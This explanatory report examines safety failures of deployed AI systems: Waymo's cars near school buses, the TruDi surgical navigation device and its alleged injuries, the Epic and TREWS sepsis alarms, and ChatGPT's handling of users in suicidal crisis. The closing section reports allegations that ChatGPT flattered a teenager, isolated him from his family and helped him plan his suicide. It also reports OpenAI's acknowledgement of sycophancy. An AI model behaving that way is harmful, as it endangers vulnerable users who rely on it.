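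Waymo also had options between a full suspension and normal service. In 2026 it found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, and it tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent fix, according to an NHTSA recall notice. It restricted freeway driving when its cars risked entering closed construction zones on freeways, according to another NHTSA notice. For school buses, it could have routed cars away from bus stops when children use them, or returned to the pre-August prediction method if that was technically possible. Passengers would have had longer journeys. Under the British ALARP standard, Waymo would have had to show that this inconvenience was grossly disproportionate to the risk to the children, and a few extra minutes of travel would probably not have met that test.

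## TruDi: adding machine learning to a surgical device

The TruDi Navigation System shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. In 2021 Acclarent, then a Johnson & Johnson company, added machine learning to it. Many more reports of malfunctions and injuries followed, and two patients who had strokes sued. Waymo publishes how far its cars have driven, but the US database of medical device reports doesn't count the operations in which a device was used, so the reports alone can't show whether the change made TruDi more dangerous. Nobody has established whether the machine learning contributed to any of the injuries.

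### What the device does

Surgeons reach the sinuses through the nostrils and work close to the eyes, the brain and the carotid arteries, which carry blood to the brain. TruDi works a little like satellite navigation, using a CT scan taken before the operation as the map. A company summary that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published in January 2020 describes how it works. A pad generates a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument, and the software calculates the tip's position from that current. The surgeon uses a probe to line up the patient's face with the scan, and a tracker on the forehead corrects for head movement. The screen shows the tip as an icon on the scan and updates its position ten times a second.

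TruDi did all of this without machine learning. In September 2021, Acclarent (2021) announced two additions that used it. TruSeg labels structures such as the eyes and brain on the scan and alerts the surgeon when an instrument approaches one. To connect two points, TruPath draws the shortest path that does not cross bone. Machine learning helps interpret the scan, but TruDi still locates the instrument by magnetic tracking.

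TruDi can mislead a surgeon by showing the icon in the wrong place on a correct map, or by showing a correctly placed icon on a map with a wrong or missing label. Only the second error comes directly from the machine learning, although new code can also disrupt functions that worked before.

### The reports and the lawsuits

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (February 2026) compared reports the FDA received before and after machine learning was added to TruDi. In the roughly three years before the addition, the agency received seven reports of malfunctions and one of an injury. Since then it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events, and at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of those injuries allegedly occurred after TruDi gave surgeons the wrong locations for their instruments. Reportedly,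 cerebrospinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another patient's skull. Two patients had strokes after damage to a carotid artery.

Marc Dean operated on both stroke patients. Each had a sinuplasty, in which the surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen the opening of a sinus. Erin Ralph's operation was on 23 June 2022, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1436* (2026). She spent five days in intensive care, and surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell. More than a year later she still had trouble walking without a brace. Donna Fernihough had a stroke on the day of her operation, 19 May 2023, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1528* (2026).

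Ralph alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI in the device as a marketing tool, that Dean warned the company about unresolved problems, and that Acclarent lowered its safety standards to reach the market sooner. She also alleges that the company set a goal of only 80 per cent accuracy for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave the warning, and a court order keeps the supporting material confidential.

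Acclarent denies the allegations and says that it only distributed TruDi. The FDA's 2020 file does name another company, Biosense Webster (Israel), as the physical manufacturer. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there was no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. It said the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong.

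Both lawsuits were still in progress when Reuters published its investigation. Before Ralph sued, she had wanted to question Acclarent under oath to find out whether she had a case, because she did not know whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor who monitored her nerves during the operation, or the device. In June 2024 a Texas appeals court held that she had not shown why she needed to do this before filing a suit (*In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, Walker, 2024). The court did not rule on TruDi's safety, but the dispute shows how little an injured patient can find out alone. Ralph's lawyer was still trying to learn who had supplied the AI and whether anyone had checked that it was not guessing at the anatomy.

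### Why the counts do not establish a cause

The FDA collects reports in a public database called MAUDE. Manufacturers must generally report a death or serious injury within 30 days of learning that their device may have caused or contributed to it. Doctors and patients can report voluntarily. KFF Health News' *Patients Facing Death Are Opting for a Lifesaving Heart Device* describes the database's weaknesses. Reports can be wrong or incomplete, one incident can produce several reports or none, and hospitals may hold back details for fear of lawsuits. The FDA was also years behind in publishing follow-up reports. Above all, the database does not include the number of devices in use.

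KFF Health News examined the HeartMate 3, a heart pump that has appeared in more than 4,500 reports of possible device-related deaths since 2017. A former FDA official considers that number a warning. A surgeon who helps oversee a separate registry of heart pumps replies that the HeartMate 3 has the best outcomes of any pump of its kind. Patients who receive one are usually close to death already, so many of them would die even if every pump worked perfectly. The registry also records how many pumps surgeons implant, so deaths can be compared with the number of implants. Surgeons had implanted some 12,000 to 14,000 HeartMate 3s when KFF examined the device.

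For TruDi, the same reports could mean that the device became safer or more dangerous. The numbers of operations here are invented:

| | Before the change | After, if use grew 25-fold | After, if use grew fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Operations | 8,000 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| Rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 400 |

The rate would have stayed the same if surgeons had done 12.5 times as many operations in the second period as in the first. That is a large increase, but the first US cases took place at two facilities in April 2018, according to Hearing Review, so the earlier period includes the months when hardly anyone owned a TruDi. If a quarter of the later reports were duplicates, about a ninefold increase in operations would have been enough to keep the rate the same.

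The injuries are fewer and even harder to interpret, with one before the change and at least ten after it. If the risk per operation stayed the same and surgeons did five times as many operations after the change, there would be about a 43 per cent chance that no more than one of 11 injuries happened before it. That chance falls to about 8 per cent if they did only twice as many operations, and to less than 1 per cent if the number did not grow. The case for suspecting the new software therefore depends almost entirely on how many operations surgeons did in each period, which the FDA's database does not record.

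The operations may also have become harder. The FDA cleared a second version of TruDi in January 2020 for surgery at the base of the skull as well as in the sinuses. If surgeons gradually took on more skull-base operations, injuries would have risen even if machine learning played no part. Surgeons may also have reported problems more readily once they knew the device contained AI.

To settle the question, investigators would need to know how many operations used each software version, what type each operation was, and whether TruSeg and TruPath were switched on. They could then compare similar operations with and without the two features. For each injury, they would also need a recording of the screen, which an independent surgeon could compare with the patient's scans from before and after the operation. A misplaced icon would suggest a problem with the tracking, and a missing label would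 suggest a problem with the machine learning. If both were right, the cause was probably something else.

In September 2023, Acclarent began a recall over an undisputed fault in TruDi's software. According to the FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023), version 2.3.1 showed the tip of a curette, a scraping instrument, in the wrong place. The possible consequences included a leak of cerebrospinal fluid and damage to the patient's sight or the base of the skull. The company told hospitals to stop using the curette with TruDi until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA gave the cause as a "software design change" and did not mention machine learning. The recall is not direct evidence for either lawsuit, since both strokes followed balloon procedures. But it shows that a software update could make TruDi display an instrument in the wrong place, the kind of error most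 of the injury reports describe, and that an investigation of the AI alone could miss such a fault.

### Clearance by similarity

Most medical devices that use AI reach the US market without the patient trials that new drugs must go through. They do so through a procedure called *510(k) clearance*, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, known as the *predicate*. The new device can then serve as the predicate for a later one. The FDA (2018) cleared the first version of TruDi in March 2018. That version became a predicate for the second, which became the predicate for the third in July 2023.

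The results for positional accuracy show how a device can change along such a chain. In these tests, engineers simulated the whole procedure and measured how far the displayed tip was from its true position:

| System | Cleared | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Fiagon, a rival system | Before TruDi | 1.79 mm |
| TruDi, first version | March 2018 | 0.63 mm |
| TruDi, second version | January 2020 | 1.1 mm |
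| TruDi, third version | July 2023 | 1.2 mm |

The average error nearly doubled between the first and third versions, yet each version passed as equivalent to a predicate. The company also cited the less accurate Fiagon system as a predicate for the second version. Every error is still within TruDi's specification of 2 mm, and the tests may have differed, since the second version covered more of the head. But comparing each version only with its predecessor can hide a gradual decline, so a manufacturer should also compare each new version with the best one it has made.

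The FDA accepted that the third version did not need clinical data. The company had compared TruDi's positions with those of a highly accurate robot, tested the software's functions and run simulated procedures, which is a sensible way to test magnetic tracking. The new version also let surgeons edit the labels on the scan by hand and see the path to the target in three dimensions. The public summary lists both as software enhancements but does not state how often the automatic labels are right. The review took 28 days under a shortened process called a Special 510(k), according to the FDA's *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* (2023).

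A trial on patients would not necessarily have revealed a risk of stroke. If one operation in 10,000 led to a stroke, the rule of three implies that researchers would need 30,000 stroke-free operations to show that a new version was no worse. Label accuracy is much easier to test. Several surgeons can mark the arteries on a few hundred old scans, and engineers can count how often the software misses one, without risk to patients. The best argument against the FDA's approach is that it doesn't clearly require this easier test, rather than that it omits large trials.

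### Changes after clearance

Manufacturers change software much more often than they change a scalpel. Under US rules, a manufacturer needs a new clearance if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The manufacturer makes that judgement first, and for smaller changes it only has to keep a record. For example, the recalled version 2.3.1 still came under the clearance from January 2020.

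Models that learn from data fit this system badly, because a company may want to retrain them every few months. The FDA addresses this with the *predetermined change control plan*, in which the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will retrain and test the model, and what new risks each change could bring. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can release any update that stays within the plan without applying again. Congress put this option into law in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance on the whole life of an AI device, including what evidence manufacturers should submit and how they should monitor performance after release. Even final guidance only makes recommendations, and manufacturers may meet the legal requirements in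 other ways.

The third version of TruDi had no such plan. A plan would suit the regular retraining of TruSeg on new scans, but not Acclarent's 2021 change, which gave the device new functions. A plan is also only as strict as its tests. If the FDA authorised one with a low accuracy threshold, the manufacturer could keep releasing inaccurate models without another review.

### Recalls and reviewers

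TruDi is one of many AI devices with reported problems. Reuters cites an August 2025 research letter in *JAMA Health Forum*, by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale, that linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43 per cent came less than a year after the FDA authorised the device, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

Early recalls suggest that companies are finding faults in use that they could have found in testing. But many AI devices are new, and a device that has been on sale for two years can only have had early recalls, so part of the difference may be due to age. A recall of an AI device may also concern a cable or a battery rather than the AI. And some recalls are a good sign, because a company that looks for faults is more likely to find them.

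The FDA's capacity to review AI devices has shrunk while their number has grown. It has authorised at least 1,357, twice as many as it had by the end of 2022. Current and former employees told Reuters that the unit whose scientists tried to "break" the models in these devices had about 40 people in early 2025 and then lost about 15 to layoffs and departures. A second unit, which wrote policy on digital devices, lost about a third of its staff of 30. Two former employees said the workload had nearly doubled for some reviewers. The health department says that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards as before and is still recruiting. The cuts mean that more now depends on the manufacturers' own controls, but they cannot explain what happened with TruDi, because the FDA cleared its third version in 2023, before the cuts.

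### Treating the model as a new hazard

A manufacturer that adds a model to a working device should repeat the hazard analysis, because the device can now fail in new ways. For a system like TruDi, part of the analysis might look like this:

| What goes wrong | What the surgeon notices | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| The software misses an artery on the scan | No alert near the artery | Scans that several surgeons have labelled, including unusual anatomy |
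| The suggested path runs close to an artery | A route that looks safe | Measure the smallest gap between each path and the arteries |
| The new code shifts the displayed tip | An instrument that seems to be somewhere else | Check every instrument with every release against a robot |
| The surgeon comes to rely on the alerts | Nothing unusual | Simulated operations in which an alert fails |

The last row describes the same complacency that affected Uber's and Tesla's drivers. A surgeon who has heard the alert work a hundred times may take silence to mean that no artery is near. In that case, a missed label is more dangerous than having no labels at all. If the software cannot find the carotid artery reliably, marking that region as unchecked would be safer than leaving it blank.

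### Accuracy where it matters

The alleged goal of 80 per cent accuracy means little until someone specifies what the software has to get right. Editing one in five automatic labels would take surgeons a few minutes, whereas failing to find the carotid artery in one in five patients could lead to strokes. High overall accuracy can also be misleading, because if the artery takes up half a per cent of a scan, software that misses it completely can still label 99.5 per cent of the scan correctly.

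A manufacturer should therefore set a separate threshold for each structure, based on how much harm a mistake would cause. The threshold for an artery should limit the number of patients whose artery the software misses, and the threshold for a sinus wall can be looser.

Labelling and tracking errors also combine. TruDi's specification allows a typical tracking error of 2 mm. If the edge of a label is typically off by another 1.5 mm, and the two errors are independent, the combined error is the square root of 2² + 1.5², or 2.5 mm. An alert that sounds when the tip appears to be 2 mm from an artery could easily come too late. An alert at 5 mm leaves more room, but in a passage only a few millimetres wide it might sound so often that surgeons switch it off. Choosing a workable distance therefore requires tests with surgeons.

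### Advice from people the company pays

Dean began consulting for Acclarent in 2014 and received more than $550,000 in fees through 2024, including at least $135,000 related to TruDi, according to federal records that Reuters examined. The surgeon who praised the new software in Acclarent's announcement was also a paid consultant, as a footnote disclosed. Integra says Dean no longer consults on TruDi.

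Device companies need advice from surgeons, and it is reasonable to pay for it. Paid consultants can still raise concerns. If Fernihough's account is correct, one warned the company, but the warning failed because nobody with the power to delay the release acted on it. A manufacturer can reduce the influence of fees by having surgeons who receive no money from it approve the accuracy thresholds and review the injuries. To keep warnings from being ignored, it should record every warning from a consultant and require a named safety officer with stop authority to answer it in writing before release. Patients should also know about the fees, since they may assume that their surgeon chose the device purely on its merits.

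### Counting the operations

MAUDE doesn't record how many operations TruDi is used in, but TruDi runs on a computer in the operating room, which could count them. With the hospital's permission, the manufacturer could collect these counts by software version, type of surgery and features in use, without patients' names. Hospitals can run their own checks, as some have done for sepsis alarms, but a single hospital does too few sinus operations to detect a rare injury.

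Even a manufacturer with data from every hospital would take a long time to discover that an update was more dangerous if it counted only injuries. Suppose the old software injures one patient in 5,000 and the new version doubles that rate. After 5,000 operations, the company would expect two injuries instead of one, which could easily be chance. The difference would become clear only after something like 50,000 operations, with 20 injuries instead of 10. Near misses, such as an icon that the surgeon can see is in the wrong place, should be much more common. If they occur in one operation in 200 and the new version doubles that rate too, the company would see about 50 instead of 25 in the first 5,000 operations, early enough to withdraw the update before most of the injuries happen.

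The manufacturer could also release the update first to a randomly chosen half of the hospitals and compare the two groups over the same months. Growth in sales, harder operations and a greater readiness to report would then affect both groups about equally, so a large difference between the groups would probably be due to the software.

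## Sepsis prediction: checks by the hospital that uses the system

Sepsis is far more common than injuries in sinus surgery. A large hospital can see ten cases a day, so it can test a sepsis alarm on its own patients and learn within weeks how many cases the alarm catches. But hundreds of American hospitals started using the same alarm before anyone outside the company that sold it had tested it adequately.

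In sepsis, the body damages its own organs through an uncontrolled reaction to an infection. One in three patients who die in a US hospital has it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Antibiotics and fluids work best early, but the first signs, such as a fast pulse or confusion, have many other causes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4 per cent rise in mortality, which means 104 deaths where there would have been 100. That research compares patients whom doctors happened to treat sooner or later, so the true effect of an hour's delay could be larger or smaller.

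### From a score to an alert

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses the data in those records to give every patient a new sepsis risk score every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold. When a patient's score passes it, an alert appears on a screen, and a doctor or nurse has to decide whether the patient needs treatment. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

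### The test in Michigan

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the scores from Epic's sepsis model with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Its main measure was the *area under the curve* (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the study found 0.63.

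They counted an alert whenever the score reached 6. On a ward of 100 patients, their results would look roughly like this:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 2 | 16 | 18 |
| No alert | 5 | 77 | 82 |
| All patients | 7 | 93 | 100 |

Staff would check 18 patients to find two with sepsis, and another five would develop sepsis without an alert. Doctors had often already started treatment. Of the 6,971 hospital stays with an alert, only 183, or one in 38, involved a patient with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

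A nurse who finds no sepsis in eight of every nine flagged patients will eventually dismiss the alert without looking, which hospitals call *alert fatigue*. Nurses stop answering the alarm because it is usually wrong, unlike drivers who stop watching a car because its software seldom fails. In MedCity News (2021), Andrew Wong, the study's first author, described the system's benefit over usual practice as minimal.

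The gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's came partly from how Epic had built the model. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor already suspected sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the model did no better than chance when researchers later repeated the test using only data from before patients had received tests or treatment.

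The model has also performed poorly at hospitals other than Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) pools three studies of the original model and reports a combined AUC of 0.65. Results varied between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals, which found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, although those hospitals most need a working alarm.

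### Epic's reply and the second version

Epic objected that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning that a hospital should do first, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The objection about the threshold fails. The model already missed two-thirds of the cases, and a higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but missed even more cases. The AUC does not depend on the threshold. The objection about tuning is fairer, but in making it Epic conceded that a hospital should not switch the model on as delivered.

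In 2022 Epic released a second version. A spokesperson said in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* that Epic adopted Sepsis-3 after consulting doctors. Sepsis-3 is an international definition that combines a suspected infection with new organ damage. A hospital can retrain the new version on its own patients' data.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The old version ran in the background for comparison. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and the new version did better at every site. The researchers set each site's threshold so that the alarm caught 60 per cent of cases:

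| Health system | AUC | Threshold needed | Patients with an alert who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

For the cases it caught, the new version typically gave clinicians a useful warning, between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before they first acted on a suspicion of sepsis. But at these thresholds it still missed four cases in ten, and most alerts were false. The study did not measure whether fewer patients died. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 health care organisations still used the first.

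A high AUC can also make a model look more useful than it is. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, the second version reached 0.89 across all patients but only 0.75 among those the emergency department admitted to hospital. Two-thirds of all visits ended with the patient going home, and it is easy to tell somebody with a sprained ankle from somebody with sepsis. A hospital that wants an alarm for its wards should look at the lower figure.

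### TREWS and the cost of waiting

Abandoning sepsis alarms because of the Michigan results could also lead to deaths. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University developed another alarm, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). A 2022 study in *Nature Medicine* covered 590,736 patients monitored by TREWS at five hospitals. The analysis focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before they received antibiotics. It compared patients whose doctor or nurse confirmed the alert within three hours with those whose alert was confirmed later or not at all.

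After adjustment for how ill the patients were, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95 per cent interval 1.7 to 5.1) in the group with a prompt response, a relative reduction of 18.7 per cent. These figures imply about 14 deaths per 100 patients instead of 18, or one fewer death for every 30 patients.

Suppose a hospital group treats 1,000 such patients a year, and that without the alarm they would die at the same rate as the patients who got no prompt response. If the prompt response caused the whole difference in death rates, delaying the alarm by a year would lead to 33 more deaths. If it caused a quarter of the difference, there would be about eight more.

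The study cannot show which of these is closer to the truth, because every patient in the comparison had TREWS and nobody randomly assigned which patients got a prompt response. Doctors may confirm an alert quickly when the case is straightforward, and hesitate over a patient with several illnesses who is more likely to die anyway. A quick response may also be a sign of a well-staffed ward. The researchers could adjust only for differences that appeared in the records. Doctors also hurry to the sickest patients, though, which could make the study understate the benefit.

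There is less randomised evidence. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) covers 11 studies, of which only three measured what happened to patients or their treatment. One of the three was a randomised trial at a single centre in Thailand, where 68 per cent of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, against about 60 per cent in the usual-care group. This makes it plausible that an alarm speeds up treatment, but it doesn't establish how many lives that saves.

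The way hospitals introduced the systems surely played a part in TREWS's success and the failure of Epic's alarm. An alert that nobody confirms can't help anyone. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, an interview study with 20 clinicians at one TREWS hospital, reports that the hospital ran the system in its emergency department for about five months before extending it to the wards. But Epic's first version was also a poor model, and introducing it carefully would not have fixed that.

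Better evidence comes from evaluating one model in two ways on the same patients. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied the second version of Epic's model, without retraining it, in 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine near Boston. They found six false alerts for every true one when they counted each patient once, and 24 when they checked the scores hour by hour, as staff would see them. The AUC was 0.86 by the first method and 0.62 by the second.

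To reduce the number of alerts, many hospitals mute the alarm for some hours after each one. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because the reduction is large. But in the Tufts data, an eight-hour mute cut the AUC further, to 0.53, which is hardly better than chance. A false alert at 8 am can silence the alarm until 4 pm, even if the patient develops sepsis at noon. A hospital should therefore test its muting rule as carefully as the model, and perhaps let a sharp rise in the score override the mute.

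### Before staff see an alert

The hospital, as the deployer, controls most of what decided these results. It starts by checking the model against old records of patients whose outcomes it already knows. To do this, it has to choose a definition of sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues applied three common definitions to the same 198,494 visits at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2 to 2.9 per cent. The hospital should also discard every score from after a doctor had begun to act, or it will repeat Epic's mistake. FDA clearance does not show how a device performs on this hospital's patients.

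The next check is a silent trial, in which the model scores real patients as they arrive but staff do not see the results. The Coalition for Health AI, an alliance of health systems, technology companies and patient groups, includes this step in its guide to AI projects and calls it a "prospective, silent evaluation" (CHAI 2024). Mass General Brigham retrained the second version of Epic's sepsis model on about 250,000 earlier visits, then ran it silently at nine hospitals for almost six months before deciding whether to use it.

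A silent trial can reveal problems that overall accuracy figures miss. Epic advises against relying on the second version's scores in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At the University of Michigan, 30 per cent of patients with sepsis met the definition within that hour and without a blood count, so they had no reliable score before then. Wong, Currey and colleagues excluded these patients from their accuracy figures. The hospital needs another way to screen such patients.

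The trial also has to come before launch because, once doctors see the alerts, the alerts affect the records used to test the model. Under Sepsis-3, researchers identify a suspected infection by the doctor's orders for cultures and antibiotics. If a false alarm prompts a doctor to order both, it can be recorded as a case of sepsis, which makes the model look more accurate than it is.

If the alarm works, though, patients it could have saved die each month it is kept silent, so the trial should last no longer than necessary. A hospital needs about 92 cases (1.96² × 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1²) to estimate the share caught to within ten percentage points, assuming that share is about 60 per cent. The three Tufts hospitals recorded 1,049 cases in eleven weeks, so together they would have had enough in a week. Separate estimates for intensive care or for cancer patients would take longer. A small hospital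 with 3,000 visits a year and the same rate of sepsis would need about eleven months, and would do better to pool its data with similar hospitals.

The people who will answer the alerts should then set the threshold. At a threshold of 9, the alarm at Mass General Brigham would have caught 82 per cent of cases, and staff would have had to check 8.7 patients for each case caught. That is about 250 patients a day across the nine hospitals, or an average of 28 at each. If a check takes ten minutes, each hospital needs nearly five hours of staff time a day. A nurse manager can say whether staff have that time. If they don't, the hospital can hire more staff, or raise the threshold and accept more missed cases.

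Copying another hospital's threshold is risky. To catch 60 per cent of cases, Emory needed a threshold of 37 and Michigan needed 14, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60 per cent at Emory's setting. *AI Governance*, from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), a US non-profit organisation, recommends explicit "go/no-go thresholds". A hospital should write these down before it sees the trial results, when nobody yet has a reason to change them.

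### After the alarm goes live

In the American Hospital Association's survey for 2024, 74 per cent of hospitals that used predictive AI said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluating it. A committee can bring in nurses, doctors and engineers, but each member may assume that another is checking the figures. One named person should therefore be responsible for receiving the reports and answering complaints from ward staff, and should have the authority to stop the alerts.

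The owner's main task is to watch for *drift*, a change in performance after launch. Drift can occur even when the model stays the same, because the patients change or the laboratory switches to a different test. When COVID-19 arrived, sepsis alerts from the first version of Epic's model jumped at 24 hospitals even though they had fewer patients, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Nurses would have faced the extra alarms while the pandemic was already straining them.

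Counting alerts per 100 patients each day takes almost no effort and would show a jump like that immediately, but it would not reveal a model that raises the usual number of alerts on the wrong patients. To detect this, the hospital must compare alerts with confirmed cases. Mass General Brigham did so week by week during its silent trial and found no drift. The hospital should repeat the comparison after any update from the vendor.

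The owner also needs a way to switch the alarm off without leaving patients unprotected. Wong, Currey and colleagues would have preferred to test both versions silently, but could not because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in that position may keep a bad alarm running because it has no alternative, so it should have a fallback ready, such as a checklist that nurses complete at each shift change, and practise using it. Returning the model to silent mode is better than deleting it, because engineers can then study what went wrong.

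### National guidance and what hospitals do

In September 2025, CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, which covers most of these controls. It advises hospitals to designate people with technical expertise to lead the work, ask vendors how they tested a tool, check it on local data and keep the governing board informed. Tools that influence treatment need more frequent checks than tools for paperwork. It also asks hospitals to report AI-related harm and near misses confidentially to an independent body, so that hospitals can learn from each other's incidents.

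Like NIST's framework, the guidance is voluntary and sets no limits of its own. That is defensible for a document that also covers billing software, but a hospital with a policy, a committee and a dashboard could follow the guidance and still run the first version of Epic's sepsis model.

CHAI followed with detailed playbooks on 27 May 2026, according to its *Governance Playbook Spotlight* (2026), and days later the Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification. The certification covers the hospital's governance and not the individual tools, as Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* points out. It therefore does not prove to patients that the sepsis alarm works.

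Surveys suggest that local testing is common but not universal. In 2023, 65 per cent of US hospitals in one survey used predictive models, and 61 per cent of those had checked them for accuracy on their own data, according to MedTech Dive. In the 2024 round, 82 per cent of hospitals that used such models said they had evaluated accuracy for at least some of them, and 71 per cent for all or most. Another 15 per cent did not know. These figures are self-reported, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a six-month silent trial to a brief look at the vendor's own material.

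Small and independent hospitals were less likely to use predictive models. In 2024, 37 per cent of independent hospitals used them, compared with 86 per cent of hospitals that belonged to a larger system. Hospitals within a system were also more likely to test their models locally. An independent hospital therefore risks running an untested alarm or having none, and it has the fewest cases for judging whether an untested alarm is better than none. Epic could help by publishing results for each version of its sepsis model by type of hospital, including the share of cases missed and the number of false alerts.

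## ChatGPT: users in suicidal crisis and users seeking medical advice

OpenAI builds and runs ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022, and sends its answers directly to users, who may want help with an essay or may be thinking about suicide. A hospital that buys a sepsis alarm can test it on its own patients before any nurse sees an alert, but no organization between OpenAI and the user does this for ChatGPT. OpenAI therefore has to make those checks itself, and it often knows very little about the person typing.

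### How a general-purpose product becomes life-critical

A hazard analysis normally starts from the intended use, but people can start using a chatbot in new ways even if the software hasn't changed. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that people had started to ask ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice". The company had seen less of this a year earlier and had not made it a primary focus.

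A chatbot's excessive agreement does little damage when a user asks about a poem, but it could contribute to a suicide when a user writes that their family would be better off without them. Both can happen in one conversation. Fortune (2025) quotes Ryan McBain, who studies chatbots at the research organisation RAND, on the "gray zone" between treatment, advice and companionship, where a conversation that starts innocently can go in many directions.

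In *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so this was about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the two groups partly overlap. By February 2026, ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 0.15 per cent of them would be at least 1.35 million people.

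These figures do not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal. In US government surveys, about one adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so any service this large will have such people among its users. But even a rare failure will affect many of them. If ChatGPT responded dangerously to one in a hundred of the 1.2 million, that would be 12,000 people a week.

### The Raine family's suit

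Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. In August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for wrongful death, product liability and negligence. They allege that Adam first asked ChatGPT for help with homework, and that it became his confidant, isolated him from his family, discussed methods of suicide and helped him plan his death, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

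The parents also allege that OpenAI failed to act on its own monitoring. By their count, reported in Fortune (2025), Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm. The parents say OpenAI could have stopped the conversations, as it does when users ask for copyrighted material, but never did. If they are right, OpenAI's systems detected the risk, but OpenAI had not set them up to trigger any response that would have protected Adam.

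OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. In a November 2025 court filing, quoted at length by Insurance Journal (2025), it said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had reported suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he first used it. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI added that the complaint quotes selectively from his chats. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

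OpenAI's lawyers also attribute the harm to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, Futurism reports. The terms of service required him to have a parent's permission and barred him from using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its safety measures, according to Gizmodo. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replies that Adam used ChatGPT in the way OpenAI had programmed it to act.

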